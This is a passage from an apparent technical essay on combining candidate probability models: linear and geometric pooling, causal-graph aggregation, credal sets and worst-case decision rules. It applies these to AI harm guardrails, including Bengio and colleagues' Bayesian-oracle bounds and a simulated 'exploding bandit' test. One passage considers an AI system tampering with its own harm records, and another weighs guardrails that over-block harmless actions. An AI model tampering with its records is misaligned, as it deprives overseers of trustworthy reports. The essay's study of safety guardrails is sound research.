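In the 1970s, the philosopher Keith Lehrer proposed that a group should adopt a weighted arithmetic average of its members' probabilities, a rule called linear pooling. Applied to candidate models, it gives the averaged belief. Robert Laddaga objected in 1977 that all the members might regard two propositions as independent while the group's average made them dependent. Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, quote his reason, that "prior theoretical concerns usually determine which events are considered independent". An engineer who has checked that two safeguards share no parts, power supply or software has a theoretical reason to consider their failures independent. Disagreement about how often each safeguard fails doesn't seem to give anyone grounds for dropping that judgment.

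Lehrer and Wagner replied that much agreed independence is accidental, and they used racehorses to show it. In the example below, which takes its numbers from their proof, two tipsters estimate each horse's chance of winning.

| | Horse A | Horse B | Horse C | Horse D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tipster | 1/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| Second tipster | 4/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Equal-weight average | 5/18 | 2/9 | 5/18 | 2/9 |

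For the first tipster, "A or B wins" has probability 1/3 and "B or C wins" has probability 2/3. Both are true only if B wins, which has probability 2/9. Since 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, the two propositions are independent for the first tipster, and the same arithmetic holds for the second. In the average, each proposition has probability 1/2, and 1/2 × 1/2 is not 2/9, so they are no longer independent. But neither tipster had any view about their independence, and it is hard to see why a summary should preserve it.

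Lehrer and Wagner concede in a note that independence matters when people assume it in advance, as with repeated trials, and that averaging can then lead to "puzzling anomalies". Deployments of an AI system are repeated trials, but in that case the dependence that averaging adds is useful because it lets an operator learn from a first harm.

### Only a copy keeps every independence

Lehrer and Wagner also proved that Laddaga's demand is very hard to meet. They considered rules for pooling probabilities over at least three mutually exclusive outcomes and imposed three conditions. The pooled probability of an outcome depends only on the probabilities the sources give that outcome. If every source gives an outcome probability zero, so does the pool. Any two propositions that are independent for every source are independent in the pool. The only rules that meet all three conditions copy a single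 source.

The first two conditions already force a weighted arithmetic average, for a reason given below. Now take any source with positive weight $w$, give it the first tipster's numbers, and give every other source the second tipster's. The pooled probabilities of the two propositions are $2/3 - w/3$ and $1/3 + w/3$, so independence requires

$$\Big(\frac{2}{3}-\frac{w}{3}\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{3}+\frac{w}{3}\Big)=\frac{2}{9}$$

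which simplifies to $w(1-w)=0$. Since $w$ is positive, it must be 1.

Perhaps a rule other than the arithmetic average would do better. Christian Genest and Carl Wagner closed off most of that hope in 1987 with a theorem that Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, restate. It covers every rule of the form

$$P(\omega)\;\propto\; f\big(P_1(\omega),\dots,P_n(\omega)\big)$$

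where $\omega$ is a fully specified state of the world. In other words, the ratio between the pooled probabilities of two states does not depend on what the sources think about any third state. If there are at least five states, no rule of this form keeps every independence that the sources share, unless it always copies the same source.

It is possible to see why five states make the difference. Two events divide the states into four cells (both happen, only the first, only the second, neither), and if the cells have probabilities $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the events are independent exactly when $ad=bc$. With five states, one cell can hold two of them, so that $d=d_1+d_2$. Let each letter now stand for the list of probabilities that the sources give. Keeping independence requires

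$$f(a)\,\big[f(d_1)+f(d_2)\big]=f(b)\,f(c)$$

because the rescaling cancels. Hold $a$, $b$ and $c$ fixed and shift probability from one state in the last cell to the other. The sources still regard the events as independent and the right side is unchanged, so $f(d_1)+f(d_2)$ cannot change either (leaving aside cases where $f(a)$ is zero). The sum of two values of $f$ thus depends only on the sum of their inputs, which makes $f$ a straight-line function. Moving a state with probability zero between cells shows that $f$ has no constant term. The rule is then an arithmetic average, and the tipsters' numbers finish the proof.

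With four states and one in each cell, there is no sum to preserve, only the product $ad=bc$. Geometric pooling preserves products. It multiplies the sources' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$P(\omega)=\frac{\prod_i P_i(\omega)^{w_i}}{\sum_{\omega'}\prod_i P_i(\omega')^{w_i}}$$

Genest and Wagner took their theorem as a reason to stop requiring that independence be preserved, but a weaker requirement can be met. *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation* (Wagner 2011) shows that one can preserve the independence of a fixed, finite family of variables. An engineer could name the two safeguards in advance and keep them independent, without preserving every accidental independence among compound propositions.

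### Consistent answers to sub-questions

Linear pooling gives an event the same probability whether it is listed as one outcome or split into several, but geometric pooling may not. Suppose two equally weighted models both put the chance of harm at 20%. The first assigns 19% to an outage and 1% to a data leak, and the second assigns the reverse. Linear pooling gives 10% to each kind of harm and 20% in total, which is also the average of the two models' totals. Geometric pooling gives 20% if the evaluator lists harm as a single outcome, but 9.8% if she lists outages and leaks separately, because it lowers the probability of outcomes on which the models disagree. She could therefore roughly halve the reported risk by changing the categories, even though both models agree on the total.

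The property at stake, marginalization, requires that pooling the models' full distributions and then adding up the probabilities of the states in which an event happens give the same answer as pooling only the models' probabilities for that event. Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, reports Kevin McConway's 1981 result that this holds exactly when the pooled probability of every event depends only on the models' probabilities for that event. If the pooled probability must also be zero whenever every model assigns zero, and there are at least three states, the pooling rule must be linear.

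The heart of the proof is a comparison of two cases. Let $x$ and $y$ be the lists of probabilities that the models give to an outage and to a leak, and let $F$ be the pooling function, which Wagner shows to be the same for every outcome. The pooled probabilities sum to one, so

$$F(x)+F(y)+F(1-x-y)=1$$

In the second case, every model regards an outage as impossible and gives a leak the whole of $x+y$. Since $F(0)=0$, this means

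$$F(x+y)+F(1-x-y)=1$$

Subtracting gives $F(x+y)=F(x)+F(y)$, and the only nonnegative functions with this property are weighted sums. The argument needs three outcomes; for a single yes-or-no question, other rules are just as consistent. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* extends the result to some lists of questions that leave out certain combinations of events.

Linear pooling is also inconsistent in how it handles new data. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that updating each expert and then pooling gives a different answer from pooling first and then updating. For example, the low-rate and high-rate models of an AI system have harm rates of 0.001 and 0.1. After twenty harmless deployments, pooling first and then updating puts the risk of harm in the next deployment at 1.2%. Updating first changes neither model's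 rate, so averaging the rates with the original equal weights gives 5.05%.

This inconsistency is serious for a committee with fixed weights, but it disappears in Bayesian model averaging, where the weights are updated on the data and both routes give 1.2%. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that people who start from different priors shouldn't want the two routes to agree under fixed weights, and proposes a weaker requirement that linear pooling can satisfy.

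According to Pennock and Wellman, Genest showed in 1984 that no rule can satisfy marginalization and also give the same result whether pooling comes before or after updating, unless it copies one source or fails to preserve a distribution that all the sources share. Dennis Lindley and others answered that a group's distribution need not behave like one person's beliefs. A Bayesian who averages candidate models can't give that answer, because her average is meant to be one person's beliefs.

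### What geometric pooling keeps

Geometric pooling can't keep every independence, but it keeps some that matter in practice. Pennock and Wellman prove that if all the sources share a Markov network, the geometric pool has that network too. A Markov network is a graph in which each variable is independent of all the others once its neighbors are known. With this structure, the joint distribution can be written as a product of factors, each involving only variables that are all linked to one another. Multiplying sources that share a network gives another product of factors over the same groups of variables.

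The two safeguards each fail with probability 0.01 if the design is sound and 0.30 if it is flawed. They remain independent under this rule. A serious drawback is that the pool puts the chance of both failing at only 0.38% (6.2% for each), whereas the averaged belief puts it at 4.5%, about twelve times as high.

Geometric pooling can lose an agreed independence when two independent variables have a common effect. Suppose both models agree that two safeguards fail independently with probability 10% each, so a double failure has probability 1%, and that a single failure does no harm. They disagree only about whether a double failure leads to harm, with a probability of 1% in one model and 99% in the other. In the geometric pool, the chance of a double failure is 0.2%. Each safeguard has a 9.3% chance of failing, so under independence the chance of a double failure would be 0.86%. The pool loses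 both the independence and the 1% figure that the models shared, because the models disagree about the effect of a double failure.

*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) surveys the arguments for geometric and linear pooling and finds that each succeeds where the other fails. One advantage it lists for geometric pooling is that the result obeys the laws of probability even if the sources' own numbers don't. This advantage doesn't matter for candidate models, because they are already probability distributions.

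Linear pooling keeps one kind of independence that matters when evaluators weigh test results. *Combining Evidence* (2022) considers people who agree on how probable each result is under each hypothesis but start from different priors. If a result is not evidence for or against a hypothesis under any of their priors, it is also not evidence under the average of those priors. This is because each person's overall probability for the result equals its probability under the hypothesis, which they all agree on, so the average equals it too.

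### Low estimates, zeros and learning

For a yes-or-no event, geometric pooling is equivalent to averaging the models' log-odds, so if the odds of harm rise by the same factor in every model, the pooled odds rise by that factor too. But averaging log-odds is dangerous when the models' estimates of harm differ widely.

| Estimates of harm, equal weights | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
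| 0.001 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Nine of 0.5, one of a billionth | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.999 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

In the first row, a guardrail with a threshold of 10% would block the action under linear pooling and allow it under geometric pooling. In the third row, one model's estimate of 0 makes the pooled probability 0 regardless of the other estimate, even if that model has a weight of only 1%. An estimate of exactly 1 likewise makes the pooled probability 1, and if one model gives 0 and another gives 1, the pool is undefined. The last row shows that geometric pooling isn't always less cautious. It pulls the result toward the more extreme estimate, which for rare catastrophes will nearly always be the low one. This might be reasonable if the low estimate came from better knowledge, though a better-informed model should already have a higher weight.

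Under geometric pooling with fixed weights, an evaluator also can't use the pooled belief to learn which model is right. Pooling the low-rate and high-rate models with equal weights gives a model in which deployments are independent and each has a 1.04% chance of harm. That chance stays the same whether she has seen a thousand harmless deployments or a thousand harmful ones. She could instead update the weights by Bayes' rule, but her successive forecasts would then no longer come from updating a single pooled distribution.

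In every model in the network example, the patch changes the risk of an outage. A pooling rule cannot guarantee that this property survives if it returns a model's own probabilities when that model has all the weight and its results change smoothly as the weights shift. As weight moves from the conflict model to the repair model, the pooled effect goes from plus 5 to minus 5 percentage points, so it must be zero at some weighting. With linear pooling, the effect is zero at equal weights. With geometric pooling, it is zero when the conflict model has about 62% of the weight, and at equal weights the patch looks slightly protective, with a pooled risk of 8.8% against 10% without it.

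### Settling the causal structure first

Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014) defend part of Laddaga's position in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*. In their main example, an aid agency asks experts about the risk of famine. The experts agree that drought and political instability are causally unrelated but disagree about how likely each is, so averaging their probabilities makes the two dependent. Bradley and colleagues hold that a summary should preserve independence that rests on a shared causal judgment.

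Probabilities alone aren't enough to identify which independences a summary should keep. Experts may agree that $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$ even if one thinks that $X$ causes $Y$ through $Z$, another that $Y$ causes $X$ through $Z$, and a third that the three variables are causally unconnected. Bradley and colleagues therefore combine the experts' causal graphs first, then their probabilities.

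The first stage has an impossibility theorem of its own. Suppose three experts hold these views:

- crop yields affect famine, which affects political conflict;
- famine affects conflict, which affects crop yields;
- conflict affects crop yields, which affect famine.

Two of the three experts support each link in the loop from yields to famine to conflict and back to yields, so a majority vote produces a causal loop that no expert believes in. Bradley and colleagues prove that with three or more variables, no rule can do all of the following: accept every combination of loop-free graphs, always return a loop-free graph, decide each link only by the votes on that link with no bias for or against it, and avoid copying one expert.

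Any voting threshold avoids this problem if the experts agree on the order in which things happen and allow only earlier variables to affect later ones. Alternatively, the agency can accept a link only if more than $(m-1)/m$ of the experts support it, where $m$ is the number of variables. For four variables, that is more than three quarters. However, a high threshold leaves few links, and each missing link imposes an independence that the experts may not believe in. It can also remove an effect that all the experts agree on. If each expert thinks the effect runs through a different intermediate variable, no link gets enough votes and the combined graph shows no effect. Bradley and colleagues raise this case without offering a solution.

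In the second stage, the agency pools the experts' probabilities for each variable given its direct causes, then multiplies the results. In the four-variable example, each expert supplies nine probabilities instead of fifteen. The agency can also give the climatologist more weight on rainfall and the political scientist more on conflict.

Both models contain an arrow from the patch to outages, so this method keeps the arrow in the combined graph, even though the pooled probabilities show no effect. This is an advantage because an evaluator who sees an arrow but no net effect has a reason to ask why.

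The method does worse with the two safeguards. Neither model has an arrow between the safeguards, so the method multiplies their averaged failure probabilities and gets 2.4% for a double failure instead of the correct 4.5%. The error disappears if the graph includes the soundness of the design as a common cause, because the models agree only that the safeguards are independent given the design.

Linear averaging also preserves the models' agreement that neither safeguard affects the other, provided that the evaluator asks about interventions. If an engineer deliberately disables one safeguard, the averaged probability that the other fails stays at 15.5%, whereas observing one fail raises it to 29%.

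In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020), Dalal Alrajeh, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern avoid the impossibility theorem by merging causal models only when they are compatible. They gradually relax the definition of compatibility so that models that agree on only some parts can still be merged. To handle an expert who is unsure, they replace her with several experts who each propose one of her models. If she has probability $p_i$ of being correct and gives her $j$-th model probability $q_j$, the expert proposing that model gets probability $p_i q_j$.

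Merging suits models that describe different parts of a system. It doesn't help with the server where either heavy traffic causes errors or errors cause heavy traffic, because a graph without cycles cannot contain both arrows. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (2020) proposes an alternative for experts who know different areas. It also notes that if the experts learned their models from data they can share, it is best to learn a new model from all of that data.

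### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Economists have found cases in which even unanimous agreement should carry no weight. They usually accept the Pareto principle, that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that the principle treats agreement for conflicting reasons the same as agreement for shared reasons. He calls agreement for conflicting reasons spurious unanimity.

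*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) discusses the best-known example, a duel. Two men both want to fight because each expects to win, so their shared preference depends on beliefs that cannot both be right. Suppose that each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5, and is 90% sure of winning. Each expects a gain of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. But if they averaged their beliefs, they would give each man a 50% chance of winning, and each would expect to lose 2.

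Gilboa and colleagues restrict the Pareto principle to choices that involve only identical beliefs. They prove that society's probabilities and utilities must then be linear combinations of the individuals' probabilities and utilities, respectively. For anyone who accepts their framework, this is a further argument for linear pooling, based on a more careful account of which agreements to respect.

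Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different test, in which unanimity counts only if a single belief, held by everybody, would justify each person's preference. The duel fails this test because the first man's chance of winning would have to be above 5/6 to justify his preference and below 1/6 to justify the second man's.

Identical beliefs may not be enough either. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the restricted principle can go against what everyone would prefer after pooling their private information. For example, two evaluators start with a 10% probability that a system is dangerous. Each runs an independent test and arrives at 50%, a risk at which both would still deploy the system. Each test multiplied the odds of danger by 9, so together they raise the odds from 1/9 to 9, a probability of 90%, and neither evaluator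 would deploy at that risk. Linear and geometric pooling of their beliefs both give 50%.

A decision-maker can avoid this mistake by treating the evaluators' opinions as data and modeling how they depend on one another. If both evaluators had read the same test report, 50% would be correct. *Agreement and Compatibility in Wigner's Friend Paradox* (2026), a paper on the foundations of quantum theory, favors this approach and concludes from the earlier literature that no universal pooling rule exists. The problem matters less when an evaluator has fitted the candidate models to the same data, because none of them is based on private evidence.

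Spurious unanimity is a risk when candidate models define harm differently. Suppose a company is considering a program that monitors messages for attacks. The program will record either widely, which breaches privacy, or narrowly, which misses an attack. The first model defines harm as a breach of privacy and gives wide recording a probability of 10%. The second defines harm as a missed attack and gives wide recording a probability of 90%. Without the program, both models give each kind of harm a probability of 30%.

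| | Breach of privacy | Missed attack |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 30% | 30% |
| Program, by the first model's facts | 10% | 90% |
| Program, by the second model's facts | 90% | 10% |
| Program, by the averaged facts | 50% | 50% |

In each model, the program reduces the risk of harm, as that model defines it, from 30% to 10%, so the average is also 10%. But if we average the models' probabilities for the facts instead, the program raises the risk of each kind of harm to 50%. As with the duel, no single belief supports the shared conclusion, since the probability of wide recording would have to be below 30% for the program to reduce the privacy risk and above 70% for it to reduce the risk of attacks.

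If both models used the same definition of harm, conflicting reasons would not matter. In one model, a patch might cause outages by overloading the server, and in another by clashing with other software, but the patch raises the risk whichever model is right. When the definitions differ, averaging each model's own harm figure covers only two of the four possible combinations of facts and definitions. It leaves out, for example, the privacy definition combined with the second model's facts, where the risk is 90%. An evaluator who treats the definition of harm as a separate question from how the program records should rely on the models' agreement only if it holds in all four combinations.

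## The case for keeping the models apart

Linear and geometric pooling can each lose a property that all the models share. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting the result from each model separately, along with the posterior weights. For the two safeguards, she would report that they fail independently in each model, and that the chance of both failing is 0.01% if the design is sound and 9% if it is flawed. Readers can still calculate the average of 4.5% from these numbers and the weights.

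### Credal sets and whether to fill them in

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that someone keeps as a set instead of averaging into one. When evidence arrives, they update each distribution separately.

The philosopher Isaac Levi required credal sets to be convex, meaning that they contain every weighted average of their members. He regarded each average as a permissible way to resolve the conflict among the members. For the network patch, a convex set that contains the conflict model and the repair model also contains every average of the two. In one of these averages, the patch leaves the chance of an outage at exactly 10%, so the claim that the patch changes the risk no longer holds for every member of the set.

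Independence that all the models share disappears in the same way. In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013, first published in 1992) credit Richard Jeffrey with the simplest example, which is that the distributions in which two given propositions are independent do not form a convex set. They add the case of a die whose maker has favored either 1 over 2 or 2 over 1, so that one of these faces has a chance of 3/12 and the other 1/12. A convex set that contains both possibilities must also contain the distribution for a fair die, which the evidence rules out.

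Kyburg and Pittarelli argue that using such an average can cost money. A bettor believes that tosses of a coin are independent and that the chance $p$ of heads is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. She takes the equal-weight average of the two endpoints, which gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.13 and heads followed by tails a probability of 0.17. By those odds, it is fair for her to buy a ticket for \$13 that pays \$100 on two heads, and to sell a ticket for \$25.50 that pays \$150 on heads then tails. Her opponent's expected gain from the two bets is

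$$-250p^2+150p-12.5$$

Her expected loss is zero at $p=0.1$ and $p=0.5$ and positive in between, with a maximum of \$10 at $p=0.3$. She therefore expects to lose at almost every value of $p$ she considers possible, even though her odds obey the laws of probability.

The example is a good argument against treating every average in the set as permissible, but a weaker one against Bayesian model averaging. The bettor's odds put all the weight on the endpoints, while she believes that $p$ could be anywhere between them. If she spread her weight over the whole interval instead, a bet that was fair by her odds would have an expected value of zero when averaged over the interval, so it couldn't lose money at almost every point. A Bayesian would also revise her odds as she watched the coin, but this bettor never changes hers.

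Kyburg and Pittarelli also complain that filling in the set makes people needlessly indecisive. Under Levi's rule, an action is admissible if it has the highest expected utility according to at least one distribution in the set, so filling in the set can make more actions admissible. But in the case of the trapped miners, the added action is the one the rescuers should take. With only two distributions, one for each shaft, blocking neither shaft is inadmissible because it is not the best action under either. It becomes admissible once the set includes averages that give each shaft a weight of at least 10%. Keeping the models apart is therefore a poor basis for choice if the evaluator considers only actions that are best in some model.

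*Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) traces the dispute over convexity to two readings of a credal set. On one reading, the set is a list that contains the true distribution, and the user wants to know how much the answer varies across it. On the other, the set represents a person's state of belief, as revealed by her behavior, and it is odd to distinguish the set from its convex hull. A compromise called strong independence fits the first reading without requiring or forbidding convexity. *Sets of probability distributions, independence, and convexity* offers a justification for it based on exchangeability.

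Candidate models fit the first reading. If one of them is right, there is no reason to treat their average as another candidate.

### Choosing by the worst model

Keeping the models apart gives a range of answers, so choosing an action requires a further rule. The best-known one judges each action by its lowest expected utility across the set of distributions. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, motivate it with an experiment proposed by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colors. People can win \$100 by guessing the color of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many are indifferent between the colors but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability for the second urn explains this, because black and red would both need a chance below 50%.

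Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people consider a set $C$ of distributions and value an action $f$ at

$$J(f)=\min_{P\in C} E_P[u(f)]$$

where $u$ is utility. They prove that preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Three are standard (a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and a preference for actions that do better in every state of the world). The fourth requires that mixing two actions with the same sure payoff never reverses the preference between them. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, is that someone who is indifferent between two actions likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either. Tossing a fair coin to decide which color to bet on gives a 50% chance of winning from the second urn, whatever balls it contains.

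The set $C$ in the theorem is convex, but the dispute with Levi doesn't matter here, because adding averages of models to a set never lowers the minimum expected utility. Expected utility in an average lies between its values in the models averaged. Gilboa and Schmeidler define independence using only the extreme points of $C$, the members that are not averages of others.

The highest chance of an outage is 15% with the patch and 10% without it, so an evaluator who follows the worst-case rule leaves the patch out, while one who averages is indifferent. In the cancelling example, however, the worst-case rule ranks acting and abstaining equally, as averaging does, because both have a worst case of 0.3, though in different models. The rule does recommend tossing a coin between them, because this makes the probability of harm 0.2 in both models. Keeping the models apart reveals the influence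 only if the evaluator first subtracts one probability of harm from the other within each model and then looks at the differences.

### Degrees of caution

The worst-case rule ignores the weights. Jill, the doctor with two drugs of which one cures and one kills, would have to avoid both even if she were 99.99% sure which was the cure, although the average would favor using it. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, propose a rule that uses the weights and also penalizes disagreement. In the notation for candidate models, it is

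$$V(f)=\sum_i w_i\,\varphi\big(E_i[u(f)]\big)$$

The evaluator computes the expected utility within each model, transforms it by an increasing function $\varphi$, and then averages the results across models. If $\varphi$ is linear, the ranking of actions is the same as under the averaged belief. If $\varphi$ is concave, this method penalizes actions whose expected utility varies between models. One such function is $\varphi(x)=-\tfrac{1}{\kappa}e^{-\kappa x}$, where $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution.

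Suppose an outage has a utility of −100 and no outage has a utility of 0. The table shows the known outage risk that the evaluator would consider as bad as installing the patch.

| Caution, κ | Known risk that is as bad as the patch |
|---|---|
| Near 0 (averaging) | 10% |
| 0.01 | 10.1% |
| 0.1 | 11.2% |
| 1 | 14.3% |
| Without limit (worst case) | 15% |

Klibanoff and colleagues argue that the worst-case rule mixes beliefs with attitudes. A larger set $C$ could mean that the decision-maker knows less or that she is more cautious, and her choices don't reveal which. In their smooth rule, the weights represent what she believes and $\varphi$ represents how much she dislikes not knowing. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give axioms for the special case in which she believes that data can reveal the true model, as users of Bayesian model averaging usually hope.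 Larry Epstein objected in 2010 that some thought experiments like Ellsberg's create difficulties for the smooth rule. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replies that the rule handles these experiments naturally and that they show its advantages over the worst-case rule.

### A committee with one right member

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* applies worst-case reasoning to an AI guardrail. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One unknown member has the correct theory. Averaging their estimates of harm gives each member an equal vote, which can go wrong if the correct member is in the minority. But if even the most pessimistic member considers an action safe enough, the correct member does too.

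Nearly any action looks dangerous under some far-fetched theory, so Bengio and colleagues look for a theory that is both cautious and plausible. They do this in two ways, which the following invented models illustrate.

| Model | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm | Share of weight so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 1% | 0.008 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.15 | 10% | 0.015 | 0.16 |
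| Third | 0.05 | 60% | 0.030 | 0.05 |

The averaged probability of harm is 5.3%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 8% would allow the action if it used the average.

The first method (Proposition 3.3) picks the model with the highest product of weight and harm, and uses that model's probability of harm. Here it picks the third model, and the guardrail blocks the action because 60% is above the threshold. To see why this works, let $w^*$ and $q^*$ be the true model's weight and probability of harm, and $\tilde w$ and $\tilde q$ those of the model picked. The way of picking guarantees that $\tilde w\tilde q\ge w^*q^*$. With enough independent data, the true model's weight converges to 1, so eventually $w^*\ge\tilde w$. Then

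$$w^*\tilde q\;\ge\;\tilde w\tilde q\;\ge\;w^*q^*$$

and dividing by $w^*$ gives $\tilde q\ge q^*$. The weakness is the word "eventually". The proposition says that some amount of data is enough without saying how much. If the third model were right but had a weight of only 1%, with 84% on the first, its product would be 0.006. The method would then pick the second model and report a 10% risk when the true risk was 60%.

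The second method allows for data that are not independent, which is the normal situation when an AI system's actions affect what it observes next. It rests on a limit to how far the true model's weight can fall. When an observation $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies that weight by $P^*(z)/P(z)$, where $P^*$ is the true model's forecast and $P$ is the averaged forecast. If the true model generates $z$, the expected value of the inverse weight afterwards is

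$$\frac{1}{w^*}\sum_z P^*(z)\,\frac{P(z)}{P^*(z)}\;\le\;\frac{1}{w^*}$$

where the sum covers only observations that are possible in the true model. The inverse weight therefore never grows in expectation. For a positive quantity with this property, a theorem called Ville's inequality says that the chance of its ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true model's weight never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight. If its prior weight is 1%, for instance, there is at least a 95% chance that its weight always stays at or above 0.05%.

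To use this limit, Bengio and colleagues build a plausible set. They list the models from highest to lowest posterior weight and keep a model if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The last column of the table gives each model's weight as a fraction of this combined weight. With $\alpha=0.2$, the plausible set contains only the first model, and the highest probability of harm is 1%. With $\alpha=0.1$, the set also contains the second model, and the highest probability is 10%. With $\alpha=0.01$, it contains all three, and the highest probability is 60%. The guardrail would block the action in the last two cases.

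If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true model's prior weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true model is always in the plausible set (Proposition 4.4). This holds because the true model's weight stays above $\alpha$, and the combined weight it is compared with is never more than 1. The true probability of harm is therefore at most the highest probability that any model in the plausible set assigns to it (Proposition 4.5).

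| | Proposition 3.3 | Proposition 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Independent draws from one distribution | Any process in the list of models |
| Models | Countable list, all different | Countable list, duplicates allowed |
| True model | On the list, with positive prior weight | On the list, with prior weight above α/δ |
| When the bound holds | After an unknown amount of data | At all times, with probability at least 1 − δ |

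Choosing a safe $\alpha$ thus requires a lower limit on the prior weight of a model that nobody has identified. If the true model has a prior weight of 1% and $\delta$ = 5%, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005. Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't require a plausible set (Proposition 4.3). It equals the highest product of weight and harm, divided by $\delta$ times the true model's prior weight. In the example, the bound is 0.030/0.0005 = 60, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

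Keeping both models helps when one describes harm and the other describes recorded harm. Data can't distinguish them while the recording system works, but a small enough $\alpha$ very probably keeps both in the plausible set until it fails. If the model of actual harm predicts that tampering with the records is harmful, a guardrail that consults this model can block the first attempt. Averaging would weaken the warning by multiplying that model's harm estimate by its weight.

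### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simulated game with ten possible actions. A list of ten zeros and ones describes each action's features, and another such list, hidden from the agent, determines which features add to the reward. An action's average reward is the number of positions in which both lists have a one, and the actual reward varies around it with a standard deviation of 1. If the reward exceeds a limit, the game "explodes", which counts as harm and ends the episode. The limit is roughly the average reward expected from the best action, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps.

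The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible hidden lists and updates them after each reward. It tends to choose actions with a high expected reward, but a guardrail first removes any action whose estimated risk of harm is above a threshold. If the guardrail removes all ten actions, the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes: one based on Proposition 3.3, one based on Proposition 4.5, one that used the averaged belief, and one that used the true hidden list.

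The averaged guardrail had no explosions when the threshold was low but many when it was higher, and it generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail. Even the cheating guardrail had frequent explosions at a threshold of 10%, because the threshold applies to each step separately. Twenty-five steps with a 10% risk each would give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The performance of the guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near 0, it rejected almost every action, even at higher thresholds, so the agent rarely exploded but collected little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent exploded often. The added risk increased the reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 10% and high $\alpha$, early explosions began to reduce it. For intermediate $\alpha$, the guardrail performed much like the averaged one, sometimes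 with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 was about as conservative as the Proposition 4.5 guardrail with a low $\alpha$, although the game violates the assumptions of Proposition 3.3.

In this game, the cautious method had no clear advantage over averaging. But the game was favorable to averaging because the computer drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. This guaranteed that the averaged forecasts would be correct on average, so the test doesn't show what happens when the prior is badly wrong.

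In a separate test, the agent acted at random and explosions did not end the episode. When $\alpha$ was large, the highest risk in the plausible set was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theory guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low. The definition of the plausible set may explain why. At the start of an episode, all 1,024 lists have the same weight, so the $n$-th list in the agent's ranking has a fraction of $1/n$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the plausible set keeps ten lists, chosen by an arbitrary tie-break, and discards 1,014 that are just as plausible. The theory guarantees nothing here unless $\alpha$ is below 1/1,024.

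### Too much caution

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a simple theory can fit even a very large dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They don't have a limit on how much such theories would restrict an AI system. They mention that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behavior, which would give the system evidence against these theories.

Some of the excess caution comes from judging risk without a baseline. In the chemical plant example, the precautionary shutdown reduces the risk of harm in the dangerous model from 40% to 30%. A guardrail with a 10% threshold would still block the shutdown if that model were in the plausible set. An evaluator who computes the change in risk within each model will find that the shutdown lowers the risk in both, and so has no reason to block it.

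### Evidence that widens the range

A range of probabilities can get wider whatever the evidence is. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect, called dilation, in 1993. Suppose harm has a 50% chance in each of two equally weighted models, and a warning light responds to it. In the first model, the light comes on in 90% of cases where harm is coming and 10% of the others. In the second, the light is wired backwards, so the percentages are reversed.

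| Probability of harm | First model | Second model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking at the light | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Light on | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Light off | 10% | 90% | 50% |

An evaluator who blocks actions with a worst-case risk above 60% would allow the action before looking at the light and block it afterwards, whatever she saw. If the action were valuable, she would pay to have the light covered. A Bayesian who averages never has a reason to pay to avoid free information, and critics of credal sets consider this difference a serious objection to them.

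One reply is that the wide range is accurate, because the light carries information about harm but the evaluator doesn't know in which direction. She could also judge whole plans in advance instead of judging the action again after each observation. A plan to ignore the light has a 50% risk in both models, so having the light can't make her worse off. However, she then has to follow the plan after the light comes on, when her worst case is 90%. I think testing the light is more useful. One recorded case in which it came on and harm followed would raise the first model's weight from 50% to 90%. The average of 50% doesn't show that this test is worth doing.

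### What goes on the list

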